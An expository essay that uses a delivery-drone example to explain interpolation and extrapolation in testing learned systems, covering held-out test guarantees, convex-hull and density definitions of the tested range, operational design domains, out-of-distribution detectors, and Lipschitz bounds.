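# Interpolation and extrapolation in testing learned systems

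## What does a test of a learned system allow one to infer?

Interpolation is inference about cases between those already observed, and extrapolation is inference about cases beyond them. An engineer who has measured how far a steel beam bends under loads of 10 and 20 kilograms interpolates when she estimates the bend at 15, and extrapolates when she estimates it at 40. She can use physics to support the first estimate and to judge roughly when the second will go wrong. People who test learned systems regularly make both kinds of inference, usually with much less theory to support them.

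A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from hand-written rules. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The system receives examples, often pairs of an input and the desired output, such as a photograph and the label "cat" or "not a cat". It adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the model, of which there can be billions) until it approximates the function that connects inputs to outputs. The examples used for this adjustment are the training data. Developers keep back other examples, called test data or held-out data, to see how the system does on cases it was not trained on.

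Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. It became standard practice partly because of research funding. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the American defence research agency DARPA had seen researchers promise a great deal and deliver little, and in the late 1980s it moved to concrete problems with public training data and a score on unseen data. A famous problem of this type is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, on which current methods reach an accuracy of about 99.87%. That figure is the share of correct answers on one fixed set of images, and any broader claim about reading handwriting is an inference.

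### A drone that lands in the wind

Suppose a company builds a delivery drone with a learned landing controller. The controller takes in the drone's position, tilt and speed and outputs motor commands, and the developers fitted it to recordings of earlier landings. They test the drone in a wind tunnel at 0, 5 and 10 metres per second, and it lands well each time. The company would like to claim that it also lands well at 7 m/s and at 15 m/s. The first claim is an interpolation, because 7 m/s lies between two tested speeds, and the second is an extrapolation, because 15 m/s is above all of them. The force of the wind grows roughly with the square of its speed, so at 15 m/s the air pushes on the drone more than twice as hard as in any test.

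Discussions of testing often merge three different sets of conditions. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples came. It specifies which cases can occur and how often each does. The tested range is the set of conditions that the tests cover, described by a chosen variable such as wind speed. The operating conditions are those the drone meets in use. For example, the developers might have recorded their training landings during one breezy month, in winds of 3 to 12 m/s, while customers fly all year, in winds of 0 to 16 m/s.

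| Wind speed | Within the training distribution | Within the tested range | Within the operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | no | yes | yes |
| 7 m/s | yes | yes | yes |
| 11 m/s | yes | no | yes |
| 15 m/s | no | no | yes |

The controller's training data included many examples similar to an 11 m/s wind, but nobody has tested it at that speed. The developers have watched it land in still air, which its training data did not include. A phrase like "within the system's range" doesn't distinguish conditions covered by the training data from conditions in which the system has been tested.

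Tests of a real drone also show that whether a claim interpolates or extrapolates depends on which observations it starts from. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) built a controller that follows a set flight path and adapts to the wind as it flies. They trained it on 12 minutes of flight in six steady winds, the strongest of them 6.1 m/s. Then they had the drone fly a figure of eight in steady winds of 0, 4.2, 8.5 and 12.1 m/s, and its mean distance from the path was 2.9, 3.7, 5.3 and 8.7 centimetres. Their graph labels the winds above the training data the "extrapolation region". That label is right for the model, since the strongest test wind was about twice as fast as any in its training data. But a reader who uses these results to estimate the error at 10 m/s is interpolating between the flights at 8.5 and 12.1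 m/s.

The same drone then flew outdoors, in winds of up to about 4.9 m/s. These speeds were well within the range of both the training data and the tests, and interpolating from the indoor flights would have given an expected error of around 4 centimetres. The mean error was 7.5 centimetres. O'Connell and colleagues note that the drone's estimates of its position, and so of the wind's force, were less precise outdoors because it used GPS instead of the laboratory's cameras. If the source of the position data is included as a variable alongside wind speed, the outdoor flight lies outside the tested range. With many variables, "inside" needs a geometric definition, and the usual candidate is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the tested points.

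### The other meaning of "interpolation"

In machine-learning theory, "interpolation" also means zero error on the training data. This usage comes from curve fitting, where a curve interpolates a set of points if it passes through all of them. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) adopts the term for classifiers that fit a set of points without error, and *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) still defines its "interpolators" that way. Freeborn uses both senses within a few pages, writing of the "interpolation threshold", where a growing model first reaches zero training error, and of interpolation as successful prediction inside the envelope of the training data. "Exact fit" is a plainer name for zero training error, and using it would leave "interpolation" free to mean inference between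 observed cases.

The shared word "interpolation" can mislead, because it suggests that a system with an exact fit has been checked between its training points. If the drone's controller reproduces every motor command in its training recordings, that doesn't show how it will handle new landings. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017, as Freeborn recounts, that large neural networks can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, and random labels have no pattern that could carry over to a new case. But *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018), by Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, points to neural networks, random forests and other methods that fit their training data perfectly and still do well on test data, even when many of the training labels are wrong. A system with an exact fit can therefore perform well or worthlessly on new cases, and developers have to test it to find out which.

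### What a held-out test guarantees

A held-out test supports one claim beyond the cases tried, and the mathematics behind it is solid. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish the empirical error, the average error on the test cases, from the expected error, the average over the whole distribution those cases came from. Testers can compute the empirical error, but they can't observe the expected error directly because that would take infinitely many cases.

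Hoeffding's inequality connects the two. Take n test cases, drawn independently from one distribution, and score the error on each between 0 and 1 (for the drone, 1 for a crash and 0 for a safe landing). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the measured error. The proof, which Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, sets out for the one-sided version, is short. First fix the system. Each test case now yields a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers are independent because the cases are. Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that an average of n such numbers exceeds its expected value by ε or more at no more than exp(−2nε²). The same limit applies to falling short by ε, so the probability of a miss in either direction is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

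With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the drone crashes in 3% of 10,000 test landings, the company can say with 95% confidence that the true crash rate, for landings drawn in the same way, is between about 1.6% and 4.4%. A margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many cases. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) uses the same formula to plan test sets. A margin of 10 points at 95% confidence takes 185 cases, and a margin of 1 point at 99% confidence takes 26,492.

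The formula has no terms describing the system, so it holds for a controller with ten parameters or ten billion, however the developers trained it. This generality is a large part of why held-out testing has been so useful. The result allows a good prediction of performance on further cases from the same source. The drawback of its generality, as Nagarajan observes, is that it does not explain why the system performs well on them.

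It also rests on conditions that developers can easily break. The test cases have to be independent of the system, so they can't come from the training data. Nagarajan identifies the step in the proof that fails if they do. The proof assumes that the system is fixed before the cases are drawn, but a trained system depends on its training cases. A controller that stored its training landings in a table would make no errors on them, and anyone who wrongly applied the formula to that result would conclude that the controller was nearly perfect.

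Reusing a test set causes a milder form of the same problem. If the developers try fifty versions of the controller on the same landings and keep the best, part of that version's score is luck. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Hardt and Recht, warns that the test error of a model chosen this way underestimates its true error, sometimes substantially, and that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

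The cases must also be independent of each other. A thousand landings in one afternoon, with one drone and one set of batteries, provide less evidence than a thousand spread over a year and across a fleet. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, makes a related point about cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used in turn as the test set. The training sets for different rounds overlap, so the results are not independent, and running more rounds does not necessarily add evidence.

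### An average, over one distribution

Even if the company has met all these conditions, its result only describes an average. The 95% is the probability that a test of this size gives a crash rate within the stated margin of the true average, not the probability that the next landing goes well. Suppose the developers run 10,000 landings, pick the wind for each at random from 0, 5 and 10 m/s, and see 100 crashes. The measured crash rate is 1% and, given the margin, the true average is at most about 2.4%. But all 100 crashes may have happened at 10 m/s, where the rate would then be about 3%. Or they may all have followed a particular kind of wobble just before touchdown, which occurs in one landing out of a hundred and always ends in a crash. A customer would want to know which of these happened, but the average is the same in both cases.

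Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, argue that ordinary machine-learning tests have a serious weakness, since a system with 99% accuracy may have severe faults that its 1% error rate masks. If people appear in only a few of the test images, a model's mistakes about people hardly change its score. The score also counts all mistakes equally, so mistaking a person for an animal lowers it as much as mistaking a cat for a dog.

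Developers can score each group of cases separately, and often should, but each group then has a smaller sample. With about 3,333 landings at each wind speed, the margin for each speed grows from 1.4 to about 2.4 points. Splitting the data further widens the margins and still can't show whether a particular landing will succeed. The formula is also poorly suited to rare failures because, as *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out, it is extremely loose when the true probability is close to 0 or 1.

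The guarantee also covers only the distribution that the testers sampled, which is the more damaging restriction for the drone. The company tested only at wind speeds of 0, 5 and 10 m/s, so winds of 7 and 15 m/s both have probability zero in that distribution. The controller could crash at every other speed and the guarantee would still be true. A million landings at the same three speeds would shrink the margin to about 0.14 percentage points but would not extend the guarantee to 7 m/s. Most engineers would trust a claim about 7 m/s more than one about 15 m/s, and they may well be right, but Hoeffding's inequality does not justify the distinction, because here it gives no bound for either speed.

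The company could instead test on randomly chosen flights at its customers' sites over a full year. Winds of 7 and 15 m/s would then appear in the tests about as often as they occur in use, and the guarantee would cover the average over that year's flying. It would no longer hold once the drone went on sale in a windier region or customers started landing it on boats. Hardt lists poor transfer from benchmarks to the real world among the standing criticisms of the method, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues say that held-out tests provide no guarantees about a model's behaviour in deployment.

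According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a measured score logically supports a wider conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, and whoever draws the conclusion has to state these and give evidence for them. The claim about 7 m/s requires that the controller's behaviour change gradually enough between 5 and 10 m/s for good results at both speeds to limit what can happen in between. The claim about 15 m/s also requires that whatever made the landings succeed up to 10 m/s, such as spare thrust or airflow of a kind found in the training data, persist in a wind 50% faster. Both assumptions could be true of a well-built drone, but the company would need evidence for them from a source other than the held-out guarantee.

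## How can one tell whether a new case lies inside the tested range?

If wind speed were the only variable, anyone could check whether a landing of the delivery drone lies inside the tested range. But real landings also differ in payload, air temperature, battery charge and perhaps the million pixel values of a camera image. With so many variables, there are several ways to define "inside", and the same landing can be inside the range by one definition and outside it by another.

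Testers can apply any of these definitions to their test cases, to describe what they have checked, or to the training data, to describe what the model could learn from. Most published work uses the training data, but the geometry is the same in both cases.

### Ranges and convex hulls

The simplest definition counts a new case as inside if each of its values lies between the lowest and highest observed values of that variable. With two variables this region is a rectangle, and with more it is a higher-dimensional box. The box takes little computation and catches gross omissions. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) describes a model that recommends clinical procedures for a patient older than everyone in its training set. Checking the range of ages would flag that patient and identify age as the reason.

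A box does not account for combinations, however. Suppose the drone company has tested landings in still air with no payload, in still air with 2 kg, and in a 10 m/s wind with no payload. A landing at 9 m/s with 1.9 kg lies inside the box, although nobody has tested wind and weight together. It lies outside the convex hull of the three tests, which is a triangle containing every weighted average of its corners. A landing at 4 m/s with 1 kg is inside the hull, because it is 10% of the first test, 50% of the second and 40% of the third. The landing at 9 m/s with 1.9 kg would need 95% of the second and 90% of the third, which adds up to more than 100%.

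The same check works with any number of variables. A new case lies in the hull if it equals a weighted average of the old cases, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1. Computing the whole hull is impractical in high dimensions, but Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) point out in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* that searching for the weights directly by linear programming is much faster.

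Both definitions become stricter as variables are added, and for the box the effect is easy to calculate. Take n old values of one variable and one new value, all drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. If someone sorts the n + 1 values, the new one is equally likely to land in any position, and it lies outside the old range only if it comes first or last. It lies inside with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). With d independent variables, the probability that a new case lies within every observed range is

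((n − 1)/(n + 1))^d

With 1,000 old cases and one variable, the probability that a new case falls within the old range is 0.998. With 1,000 variables, the probability that it falls within the range on all of them is about 0.14, so 86% of new cases would fall outside on at least one variable, even though they come from the same distribution as the old ones. A manageable increase to about 39,000 old cases would bring the probability back to 0.95. The convex hull always lies inside the box formed by these ranges, and reaching the same probability with the hull takes far more data.

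### The hull in high dimension

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, set out to show how much more. They call a prediction interpolation if the new case lies in the convex hull of the existing samples, and extrapolation otherwise. They start from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above

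2^(d/2) / d

and to 0 if N is below it. At d = 50 the expression comes to about 670,000 points, and at d = 100 to about 11 trillion. The theorem concerns the limit of large d, so these figures indicate a scale and not an exact threshold, but no data set of ordinary size can keep up with that growth.

The reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius. New points therefore tend to land near the edge, where they are hard to surround with training points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used this fact to argue that, under the hull definition, models of truly high-dimensional data must extrapolate even when the training and test cases share a distribution.

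Balestriero and colleagues also checked three standard image collections, because real images do not fill a ball evenly: MNIST, CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (about a million larger ones). They reduced each image to a small number of dimensions, either by keeping only a central patch or by blurring and shrinking it, and counted how many test images fell in the hull of the training images. The share dropped exponentially as they kept more dimensions and was negligible long before they reached the full image.

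Interpolation might still happen among the internal features that a network computes from an image's pixels. To test this, Balestriero and colleagues used ResNet18, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, which represents each image by 512 features. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random and repeated the count.

| Test images inside the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
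|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A case that is a weighted average of others in all 512 features is also a weighted average of them in any 30 of those features, so the shares for the full set can't be higher than those in the last column. The learned features also didn't consistently bring the images closer to interpolation. When they were replaced with 30 random mixtures of the pixels, the share of images inside the range fell to 0% for MNIST but rose to 15% for CIFAR and 22% for ImageNet.

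Balestriero and colleagues conclude that in more than about 100 dimensions a new case almost never lies in the convex hull of the training data, and therefore that current models are nearly always extrapolating. They also conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to performance, since these models often perform very well, and they call for geometric definitions of interpolation and extrapolation that would be better guides.

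Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had reached a similar result and also measured the distances to the hull. Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the hull of the training images. The farthest CIFAR-10 image was about 3,500 units of pixel distance from the hull, while two training images were on average 4,838 units apart. The test images were thus moderately far outside the hull, but much closer to it than random points would be. Yousefzadeh distinguishes this moderate extrapolation from extrapolation beyond the scope of the training data, such as using a shoe classifier to find tumours in a liver scan. Checking only whether a case is inside the hull does not separate the two, because both are outside it.

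### Replies to the convex-hull result

One reply is that the data have fewer degrees of freedom than recorded numbers. A compass heading is one quantity, but software often stores it as two, the cosine and sine of the angle, so 0° and 90° become (1, 0) and (0, 1). A heading of 45° is halfway between them, but its stored form, (0.71, 0.71), lies off the straight line between the other two, which passes through (0.5, 0.5). The new heading is therefore an interpolation along the circle but an extrapolation by the hull definition. Many researchers believe that natural images similarly lie near a low-dimensional curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values.

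Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this reply. They drew samples from a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The number of samples needed for the hull to contain a new one still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. When they instead placed the data in a flat four-dimensional space, adding dimensions around that space did not change the number needed.

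Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts these facts but argues for measuring position along the curved surface. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then compressed the activity of their last hidden layer, which had 128 units, into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. He did this with an autoencoder, a second network that passes data through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. When he put the reconstructed activity back into the original network, eight numbers, and sometimes only four, were enough to preserve its accuracy. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

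This is a good answer to the claim that interpolation never happens, but it makes the hull less useful as a test. With the same network and images, nearly all the MNIST test images were inside the hull in 8 compressed dimensions, but only about half were in 16. Whether a case counts as inside therefore depends on how an analyst chooses to describe it. Bonnasse-Gahot himself compared hull membership with distance to the nearest training image as predictors of a correct answer in the 16-dimensional space, and found that distance accounted for most of the predictive power. An image inside the hull but far from any training image was more likely to be misclassified, while one just outside and close to a training image was usually classified correctly.

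A second reply is that convex hulls still work for a few physical variables. *Data-driven Approach for Interpolation of Sparse Data* (2025) estimates particle-physics measurements between measured settings. The model performed poorly beyond the measured points, so the paper restricts predictions to the convex hull of those points. *Everything all at once* (2025), on the health effects of mixed exposures, illustrates the same approach with three pesticides. It also warns that parts of a hull may contain little or no data, which is a problem for every claim about cases between two tests.

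*Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) describes an optimiser that looks for the cheapest basket of food aid that people would still be willing to eat. Models fitted to 121,589 simulated baskets, each described by 25 quantities, predicted how palatable a basket is on a scale from 0 to 1. One of them, an ensemble of decision trees, had a mean squared error of 0.006 in ordinary validation. On the baskets the optimiser chose, its error was 0.250, or a typical mistake of half the scale. When the optimiser had to stay within the hull of the data, the error fell to 0.017. A neural network's errors in the same three tests were 0.001, 0.055 and 0.001.

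The hull helped so much here for two reasons. First, the formula of Bárány and Füredi gives only about 230 points for 25 dimensions, so 121,589 baskets could plausibly surround a good deal of the space. Second, the optimiser was searching for extreme baskets, whereas test images in a benchmark come from the same source as the training images. Falling outside a hull is little cause for concern when it results merely from having many variables, but it is a warning when something has pushed the case away from the data.

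A model can still be right about a case outside the hull. Barbiero and colleagues compared predictions inside and outside the hull on 109 public data sets, with 2 to 3,758 variables each, using the F1 score, a measure of classification quality on which 1 is perfect. Logistic regression scored 0.82 inside and 0.78 outside, a support vector machine 0.85 and 0.76, and a random forest 0.88 and 0.82. All three did worse outside on average, but most of their predictions there were still right.

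*Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* responds to the high-dimensional result by enlarging the hull by a margin ε on every side. In the food problem, with a decision tree as the model and a required palatability of 0.5, the baskets' true palatability stayed near 0.5 for margins up to about 0.25. The model could be trusted slightly beyond its data, and the wider region allowed cheaper baskets. But the simulator supplied the true palatability of every basket. Someone without a simulator would have to choose ε by testing outside the hull, which would extend the tested range.

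Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, instead add the model's output as an extra coordinate before taking the hull. They report smaller prediction errors than with existing methods on most of their test problems. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) still uses the plain hull to keep an optimiser near its samples, and mentions an ellipsoid that adapts to the spread of the data as an alternative.

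### Dense regions and internal features

Bonnasse-Gahot's result suggests measuring how close a new case is to old ones, or how many old ones are nearby. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, did this for models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Each atom's surroundings are represented by a long list of numbers. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which the data varied most, all the test cases were inside the hull of the training data. With 10 to 20 directions, almost none were inside, and the models needed the extra directions to reach their best accuracy.

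They therefore estimated the density of training data around each test case x as

ρ(x) = (k − 1) / (M·V)

where M is the number of training cases and V is the volume of the smallest ball around x that holds its k nearest neighbours. If the neighbours are close, V is small and the density is high. Errors in the predicted forces rose as this density fell, across all the materials for which they ran the comparison, while hull membership gave no information about accuracy. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) uses a related density estimate to sort its test cases into interpolation and extrapolation.

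Density handles gaps and clusters better than a hull does, but it also depends on how the data are described. Zeni and colleagues found that their measure changed with the way they represented the atoms. Suppose the drone company tests landings at wind speeds spread evenly from 0 to 10 m/s. If it records speed, the data are equally dense across the range. If it records the square of the speed, as a measure of the wind's force, the data are ten times denser at 1 m/s than at 10 m/s. A density threshold could then reject the windiest landings, even though the landings themselves haven't changed.

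One way to avoid choosing the variables by hand is to measure similarity using the model itself. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) does this with the gradients of a network's outputs with respect to its parameters. Two images are similar if adjusting the parameters to change the answer for one would also change the answer for the other. A network trained on handwritten digits from MNIST was then tested on printed ones. It did fairly well on 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 and poorly on 6, 7 and 9, and it was more accurate on digits whose gradients were closer to those of the training data. The demonstration was small, with only ten printed images per digit.

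Distances based on internal features can also fail to flag a new case, because a network learns to discard whatever did not matter in training. If every training landing took place on dry ground, the drone's controller may never have learned to represent water. A flooded landing pad could then produce almost the same internal features as a dry one, so the distance would be small even though the controller had never been trained on flooded pads.

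### Domains that people write down

Regulators and engineers usually describe the permitted range in words and numbers that people can check. In chemistry, they do this for toxicity models, which predict from a molecule's structure whether it is likely to be harmful and can make an animal test unnecessary. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental body that also sets standards for chemical testing, agreed on principles for judging such models for regulatory use. Under one of them, the developer has to define the model's domain of applicability, meaning the chemicals it is for. The definition may give ranges of molecular weight or solubility, name the chemical classes in the training data, or require a minimum similarity to known molecules, so it can combine a box with a measure of distance. A regulator has less reason to rely on a prediction for a molecule outside the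 domain, though the prediction may still be right.

The counterpart for automated vehicles is the operational design domain, the written description of the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* quotes the definition in SAE J3016, an engineering standard for driving automation. The definition covers "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A domain for the delivery drone might allow daylight landings on dry ground in winds up to 10 m/s with at most 2 kg of payload. An operator can check each condition before take-off, and the company knows which conditions it has to test. But a list of separate limits has the same weakness as a box, because it admits every combination of permitted conditions, including combinations nobody has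 tried.

Ryan and McDermid raise the more basic objection that people describe the domain in terms of rain, fog and road layout, while a learned system receives arrays of numbers and may respond to quite different properties of them. Fog that makes driving hard for a person need not make an image hard for the model. In their example, an object detector labelled a picture of street art on a building as a bus. No ordinary list of weather and road types would have marked that scene as unusual. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

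Ryan and McDermid expect that adding detail to the written domain, or testing more edge cases, will close some gaps but leave the mismatch, and may give engineers false confidence. They want engineers to probe the model to find out where it works, then build protections around the gaps, though they admit they do not know how feasible this is. The written domain is still useful, because a limit of 10 m/s keeps the drone out of stronger winds that nobody has tested. But by their argument, meeting all the written conditions is only weak evidence that a case resembles those the model learned from.

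Some researchers instead define the domain by the model's results. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, notes that researchers in the field judge whether a prediction was an interpolation only after applying the model, and count the systems it predicts accurately as inside the domain. The domain then matches the model's accuracy by definition, but it cannot be used to predict failures.

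### Automatic detection of unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to give that warning. It computes a score for each input, such as the model's confidence, the input's distance from the training data, or the disagreement among several models, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers can use the alarm in a monitor that restricts the system or hands control to a person.

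A model's confidence is the easiest score to obtain, but it can be high even for cases outside the tested range. Yousefzadeh notes that a network trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles may confidently classify a handwritten digit as a cat. In 2021 he called detecting such cases reliably an open problem.

Another approach fits a generative model, which learns the probability distribution of the training data, and flags inputs to which the model assigns low probability. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. Models fitted to the photographs in CIFAR-10 assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs themselves, so a detector that looked for low probability would not have flagged the house numbers.

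This can happen even when the model of the distribution is perfect. For 1,000 independent variables, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest where all the variables equal 0, about 10^217 times higher than at a typical sample. Yet a sample with all 1,000 values near 0 practically never occurs, because that region is so small. Similarly, a flat grey image may have a high density under a model of photographs, although hardly any photograph looks like it. Detectors can check whether the density is typical instead of merely high, but unfamiliar inputs may have typical densities too.

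Any useful detector must also accept most familiar inputs, so it leaves some region unflagged and misses any unfamiliar inputs that fall there. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that no learning method can succeed for every possible source of unfamiliar inputs, and that overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is one cause of failure. They also showed that detection is learnable under certain restrictions on the data and models. A developer who relies on a detector therefore has to specify which kinds of unfamiliar input it is meant to detect.

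Recent results show detectors working when it is clear which cases lie inside the tested range. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) trained a model on a noisy linear function of three variables, each between 0 and 1. It then tested the model on the same range, on values from 0.8 to 1.5 and on values from 1.3 to 2. The model's reported uncertainty rose at each step. But this was close to an ideal case, with only three variables, a simple function and a shift in a known direction. Detection is still difficult in high dimensions. The review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) notes that a detector based on the convex hull would flag most of the space as unfamiliar.

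Even an accurate detector can be hard to use if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one landing in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the drone's detector catches 95% of those but raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary landings. In 100,000 landings it would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 4,995 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The company could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more of the unfamiliar landings.

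## When do two passed tests say anything about the cases between them?

The claim that the drone lands well at 7 m/s depends on its behaviour changing gradually between the tests at 5 and 10 m/s. Engineers have good reasons to expect gradual change in many physical objects. They have no such reason for software until someone has examined the program. Neural networks are hard to classify because they resemble both in some ways.

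### Why engineers interpolate between tests of a beam

Suppose a steel beam bends 2 mm under a load of 10 kg and 4 mm under 20 kg, and an engineer wants to know how far it will bend under 15 kg. She knows that the bend changes continuously with the load and, from the stiffness of the steel and the shape of the beam, that each added kilogram bends it by at most another 0.3 mm. Increasing the load from 10 kg to 15 kg can therefore add at most 1.5 mm, so the beam will bend at most 3.5 mm. Reducing the load from 20 kg to 15 kg can remove at most 1.5 mm, so it will bend at least 2.5 mm.

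The limit of 0.3 mm per kilogram is a bound on the beam's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input that a function shows anywhere in a region. If a function f has Lipschitz constant L, then for any two inputs x and y in the region

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|

With tests spaced h apart, every case between them is within h/2 of the nearest test, so its output differs from that test's output by at most Lh/2. For the beam, this bound is 0.3 × 10 / 2, or 1.5 mm, and testing every 5 kg would halve it. The bound holds for every case between the tests, whereas a held-out test guarantees only an average.

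The tests can't determine L, however. The average slope between the two measurements is 0.2 mm per kilogram, so L is at least 0.2. But a beam that sagged badly at 13 kg and sprang back by 17 kg would have given the same two measurements. The engineer uses physics to rule that out. Further tests might find a steeper slope and so raise the lower bound on L, but no finite number of tests can give an upper bound.

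The same inequality applies outside the tested range. At 22 kg the bend would be at most 4.6 mm, if the limit of 0.3 mm per kilogram still holds there. Under a heavy enough load steel bends permanently and the limit no longer holds, so the engineer has less reason to trust the bound at loads further from those she worked it out for.

The bound also needs a measured quantity. A verdict of "pass" or "fail" jumps from one value to the other, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. If the beam fails its requirement when it bends more than 5 mm, a record of "pass" at 20 kg doesn't show how close the beam came to failing. The measurement of 4 mm shows that it had 1 mm to spare. Since the bend changes by at most 0.3 mm per kilogram, the beam must also pass at every load within about 3.3 kg of 20 kg.

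### The cost of a grid

Covering a single variable this way takes few tests, but the delivery drone's landings depend on many variables. Testing every combination of ten values for each of ten variables would take 10^10 landings, or about 19,000 years at one landing a minute.

Even that grid would give a weaker guarantee than ten tests of one variable. If every variable is scaled to the same range, the straight-line distance from the center of a grid cell to the nearest test is h√d/2, where d is the number of variables. With ten variables this is about 1.6h, compared with 0.5h for one variable, so the bound on the output is about 3.2 times as loose. To match the one-variable guarantee, the company would need 30 values for each variable, or about 6 × 10^14 tests.

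Engineers don't test beams or drones on such grids. They use theory to reduce the number of variables that matter, or to show that some of them act separately. Where they can't do either, the tests are so far apart that even with a modest Lipschitz constant, they can't predict the outcome between them.

### The argument that software is different

Suppose the drone's landing code is hand-written software. It rounds the wind speed to a whole number and looks up a thrust setting in a table, and a programmer has typed 41 instead of 14 in the entry for 7 m/s. The drone lands safely at 5 and 10 m/s but crashes at 7. No physical law connects the entries of the table, so the landings at 5 and 10 m/s were not evidence about what would happen at 7.

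David Parnas, a software engineer, made the general argument in 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising on computing for the American missile-defence programme known as "Star Wars". *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) describes analog systems, such as amplifiers and beams, as continuous functions that can contain "no hidden surprises" as long as their components stay within their normal operating range. Discrete systems, which switch between separate states, used to have so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has vastly more, but manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits and can test each kind of circuit exhaustively.

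Software has neither advantage. It has far too many states to test exhaustively, it seldom consists of repeated parts, and the functions that describe it are not continuous. Parnas called this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove. Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan (1990), in *Evaluation of safety-critical software*, called testing software for reliability one of the most disputed questions of the time. Parnas (1996), in the lecture slides *Testing Software*, wrote that software is hard to test "because interpolation is not valid". Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, likewise wrote that a successful test for one input "says nothing" about a similar but distinct one.

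Jackson's version is right about a tester who knows only that the program passed, but too strong for one who has read the code. A program that adds 1 to a whole number is discrete, yet anyone who reads it can see that its output never changes by more than its input does. The lookup table is dangerous because nothing limits how much neighbouring entries can differ.

Parnas also slightly overstates what continuity guarantees. He writes that in a continuous system small changes in input always cause "correspondingly small changes" in output, but this holds only if the rate of change is limited. Continuity alone guarantees only that the output will change little if the change in input is small enough, and "small enough" could be a millionth of the distance between two tests.

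### A smooth curve that goes wrong between its points

The German mathematician Carl Runge published the standard example of this in 1901. Take the function

f(x) = 1 / (1 + 25x²)

for x between −1 and 1. Its graph is a single smooth hump, with a height of 1 in the middle and 0.038 at either end. Now choose 11 evenly spaced points, at −1, −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 1, and find the polynomial of degree 10 that agrees with f at all of them. There is exactly one, and because it is an exact fit, a tester who checked it at those 11 points would find no error at all.

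Near the middle, the polynomial is also fairly accurate between the points, with an error of about 0.04 at x = 0.1. But between the last two points on each side, it swings far from the function. At x = 0.94 the true value is 0.043 and the polynomial gives 1.96, an error of about 1.92 on a function that never exceeds 1.

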